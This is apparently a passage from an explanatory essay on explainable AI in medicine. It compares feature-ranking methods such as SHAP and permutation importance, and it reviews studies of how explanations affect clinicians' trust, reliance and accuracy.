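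Whether methods rank features in the same order probably depends most on the gaps between neighbouring scores. If the leading feature scores far above the second, a change of method is unlikely to reorder them. If ten features have similar scores, small differences in prevalence, sampling or the measure of error can reorder them all. The alert models that Brankovic and colleagues tested showed the same pattern, with good agreement on the first feature and almost none on the top three. Reporting the scores and their uncertainty alongside the ranks would show readers which ranks are reliable.

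### Averaging the ranks

Istasy and colleagues merged their two rankings by taking the geometric mean of each feature's ranks, so a feature ranked 2nd and 8th gets √(2 × 8) = 4. They did not test whether merging was justified.

Averaging makes sense for noisy measurements of the same quantity, such as permutation importance from repeated shuffles of one feature, or SHAP values from several retrained models when the researcher cares more about the data than about any one model. SHAP and permutation importance measure different quantities, so averaging their ranks does not bring the result closer to a true value. The random ward code from the earlier example would get a middle rank that describes neither its influence on the predictions nor its contribution to accuracy.

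The geometric mean also favours features that rank very high on one list. A feature that ranks 1st and 12th gets 3.5 and finishes ahead of one that ranks 4th on both. This could suit a researcher drawing up a shortlist who doesn't want to miss anything either method flags, but it doesn't suit a reader who takes the merged list as a consensus.

Merging the two rankings probably did little harm in the brain metastasis study, because they were already similar. The same formula would put high blood pressure second of 12 if applied to the diabetes rankings, although permutation importance ranked it last. An ordinary average of its two ranks would put it joint fifth.

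## How clinicians use these explanations

When two methods disagree, data scientists often just choose the one they prefer. Clinicians usually see only one explanation, chosen by whoever built the software, and judge it against what they know about the patient.

### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive-care group to imagine an alarm that predicted a cardiac arrest nobody had suspected. The clinicians wanted to know which features had caused the alarm so they could compare them with their own reasoning, especially when the two conflicted. They expected feature rankings for both the individual patient and patients in general. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and which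 changes over time had influenced its prediction.

Comparing reasons in this way works only if the explanation is faithful to the model. The clinicians also wanted explanations to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and an unfaithful but medically sensible list could do this just as well.

Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) mostly thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. Eight of them wanted to combine several kinds of explanation. Staff often asked to add counterfactuals, which show how the model's prediction, though not the patient's health, would change if the patient's data were different. SHAP values don't show this, as the earlier low blood pressure example illustrates.

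### A survey of four kinds of explanation

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the US, 25 of them nurses. The model read intensive-care patients' admission notes and predicted whether they would die in hospital. Each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation:

- LIME highlighted the words that most affected the prediction.
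- Attention highlights marked the 30% of words with the largest attention weights.
- Similar patients were the three closest past cases that had the outcome the model predicted.
- Written rationales, produced by the language model GPT-4, gave the main reasons for and against the prediction.

Fifteen participants preferred the written rationales and 12 preferred LIME. If the two were equally popular, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time, so the survey doesn't show which is more popular. Nobody ranked attention first, which would happen in about one in 10,000 surveys if all four methods were equally popular. Twenty-one participants complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some were annoyed to see words such as "of" and "with" highlighted.

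These preferences are weak evidence of how faithful an explanation is. A highlighted "of", like "was" in the film review, may still mark something the network used. GPT-4 wrote its rationales from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the network's calculation. The most popular explanation was therefore an argument for the prediction and couldn't show how the network had reached it.

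Hou and Wang checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, so participants didn't see the methods' worst output. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether any of the explanations changed a decision.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation can make clinicians trust a model more, agree with it more often or make better decisions, and one of these can happen without the others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all three. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

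When participants saw the explanations, their average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change small enough to be chance. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39. On average, they agreed with the model for 70% of images without explanations and 73% with them. Some individuals changed much more, with one participant's agreement rising from 49% to 98% and another's falling from 97% to 69%.

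Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a clinician follows the model's estimate when it is better than their own and ignores it when it is worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on whether a list of important features makes advice more influential. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. For different patients, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with the feature list. Compared with no advice, the AI's recommendations shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without the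 feature list and 85 ml per hour with it. The shift in the blood-pressure drug's dose was the same with and without the list.

In the sepsis experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. In the ultrasound experiment, however, participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. The two results are compatible because the sepsis experiment measured only how closely doctors followed the advice, since nobody knows the best doses for those patients, while the ultrasound experiment measured how accurate clinicians became.

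*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found no significant change in healthcare staff's satisfaction, trust or understanding when they saw an explanation as well as the model's output.

Experiments can measure accuracy when the right answer is known or agreed. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases and compared their choices with those of three specialists. The explanations used a version of Shapley values that includes interactions between pairs of features. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with and without heat maps from SmoothGrad. *Dermatologist-like explainable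 AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists.

| Experiment | Measure | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, 10 clinicians | Average error (lower is better) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, 8 clinicians | Average error (lower is better) | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
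| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | Balanced accuracy | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Performance improved a little in all four experiments when clinicians saw the explanation as well as the prediction, but only the dermatologists' gain was statistically significant. Even among the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. In the other three experiments, clinicians saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the gain. In the study by He and colleagues, clinicians saw the same 40 cases each time, although at least a week apart.

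In the insulin experiment, clinicians' confidence also rose faster than their accuracy. Their average confidence on a ten-point scale was 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with an AI-recommended dose and 8.49 when an explanation was added. The explanation raised confidence more than the recommended dose had, but it reduced error by about the same amount, and that reduction was not statistically significant. The gains in accuracy came mainly from the less experienced clinicians.

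### Catching a wrong prediction

An explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy while making them catch fewer of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, and a doctor follows it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The doctor is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If an explanation makes the doctor follow the model 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 68%, but the doctor catches 20% of the model's mistakes instead of 30%.

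*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so any explanation that made clinicians agree more often would have improved their accuracy. An experiment with only correct advice can't show whether explanations also lead clinicians to accept wrong advice.

In a randomised experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

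The explanations in that experiment were based on chest X-ray images. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had this evidence of the fault, but it did not restore their accuracy.

Doctors were much better at stopping bad advice when it was extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 physicians in a simulated intensive-care ward with a mannequin, a bedside nurse played by a researcher, and a screen of dosing advice. The team wrote the advice themselves and made some of it unsafe by recommending far too much or too little of a drug. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations,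 or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones, so about two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe.

Every recommendation came with four explanations, including a list of the five most important features, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped the physicians spot the unsafe doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that 19 physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations about 25% more often, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance. The physicians probably recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge.

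Less obvious errors are harder to catch. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) asked ten clinicians to evaluate SHAP, a tree-based explanation and a Bayesian network for a model that predicts whether patients with COVID-19 need hospital care. A thesis by Orlowska from the same project reports that clinicians followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only half were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every correct one. The thesis describes this as potential over-reliance. It is unclear how much of it the explanations caused without a comparison group that saw only the predictions.

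A study published in August 2026 raises the possibility that explanations do more harm than good. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which primary care physicians and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only a model's prediction, while others also saw text written by a language model or images of similar conditions. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The language model's explanations raised confidence even when the prediction was wrong, and users often found vague reasons more convincing. This conflicts with the gain among dermatologists in the melanoma experiment, perhaps because specialists can judge reasons better or because the explanations differed.

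### When two explanations conflict

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses two conflicting explanations of the same alert, which predicted that a patient would deteriorate within eight hours. For one patient, the first method gave the top rank to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second left it out of its top three. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

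The disagreement bothered few participants as long as the alert was correct. They would have examined the patient anyway, and one senior doctor pointed out that different evidence can support the same conclusion. Another preferred the explanation that fitted what they already believed about the patient. Choosing this way favours the more plausible explanation over the more faithful one.

Some participants wanted explanations to show trends in vital signs instead of routine facts such as length of stay, which they already knew to be a risk factor. Leaving length of stay off the screen would make the explanation more useful for planning care, but it could hide a feature the model relies on. The boosted trees in the ward-alert study by Brankovic and colleagues probably relied on length of stay.

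These were interviews, and every alert was correct, so they don't show what clinicians do when one explanation reveals that a prediction is wrong and the other makes it look right. Testing this would require randomly assigning clinicians to see one explanation or two conflicting ones, for both right and wrong predictions, and measuring their decisions. None of these experiments compared decisions made with SHAP and with attention weights for the same prediction, tested explanations of survival curves, or measured what happened to patients.

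### Whether care should require explanations

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that testing a model's accuracy is essential but not enough. Hospitals can adopt AI quickly and widely, and a model can fail when its data change or when it relies on misleading correlations. Clinicians who can see the reasons for a model's predictions are better able to notice such failures. Developers can also use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial.

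Opponents reply that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, as long as trials show that they work. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post by a UK research hub, lists this argument along with the complaints that current methods are inconsistent and that explainability reduces accuracy. Cinà and colleagues answer that a hospital can demand both trials and explanations, and that simple models can sometimes match complex ones. They compare AI to radiography machines, which only trained staff may operate because users need to recognise when something goes wrong. On the misuse of explanations, they note that researchers often misunderstand p-values but still use significance tests.

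Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Cinà and colleagues cite, accept that explanations can help people understand a model in general, but argue that nobody can use them to judge a single prediction. A user who sees a highlighted region of an image must guess what in that region affected the prediction, and the guess may be falsely reassuring. Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem applies mainly to images, because a doctor who sees a patient's glucose or body mass index listed in an explanation knows what those values mean and can judge whether the prediction makes sense.

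That reply is only partly convincing. A doctor knows what a lactate of 6 means, but can't interpret its SHAP value without knowing how the developers calculated it. The insulin experiment also included a test with named features. In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's recommended dose but replaced its explanation with a medically implausible one. The AI's assistance then improved doctors' scores less, and sometimes lowered them, especially among junior doctors. The scores combined accuracy with confidence, however, so part of the loss may reflect reasonable doubt about a strange explanation.

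The same study shows how a legal requirement could produce false reassurance. He and colleagues added penalties to the calculation to push its values towards medical knowledge. One patient's blood glucose had risen after his lunchtime insulin was halved, yet the original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The revised explanation showed it raising the dose, which He and colleagues treat as a correction. But if the model does lower the dose in such cases, the revised explanation hides a dangerous fault that the original revealed. Specialists' agreement with the ten highest-ranked features rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, which a regulator could easily mistake for evidence that the model reasons well.

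Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation methods may not be mature enough for guidelines to require them. They suggest that guidelines allow these methods without prescribing one, and ask developers to justify their choice. The justification would help only if it included evidence of faithfulness, since clinicians readily approve of a plausible list of features. Explanations are easier to justify during development than at the bedside, because developers can test a suspicious ranking by changing the inputs or retraining the model, while a doctor treating a deteriorating patient can't.
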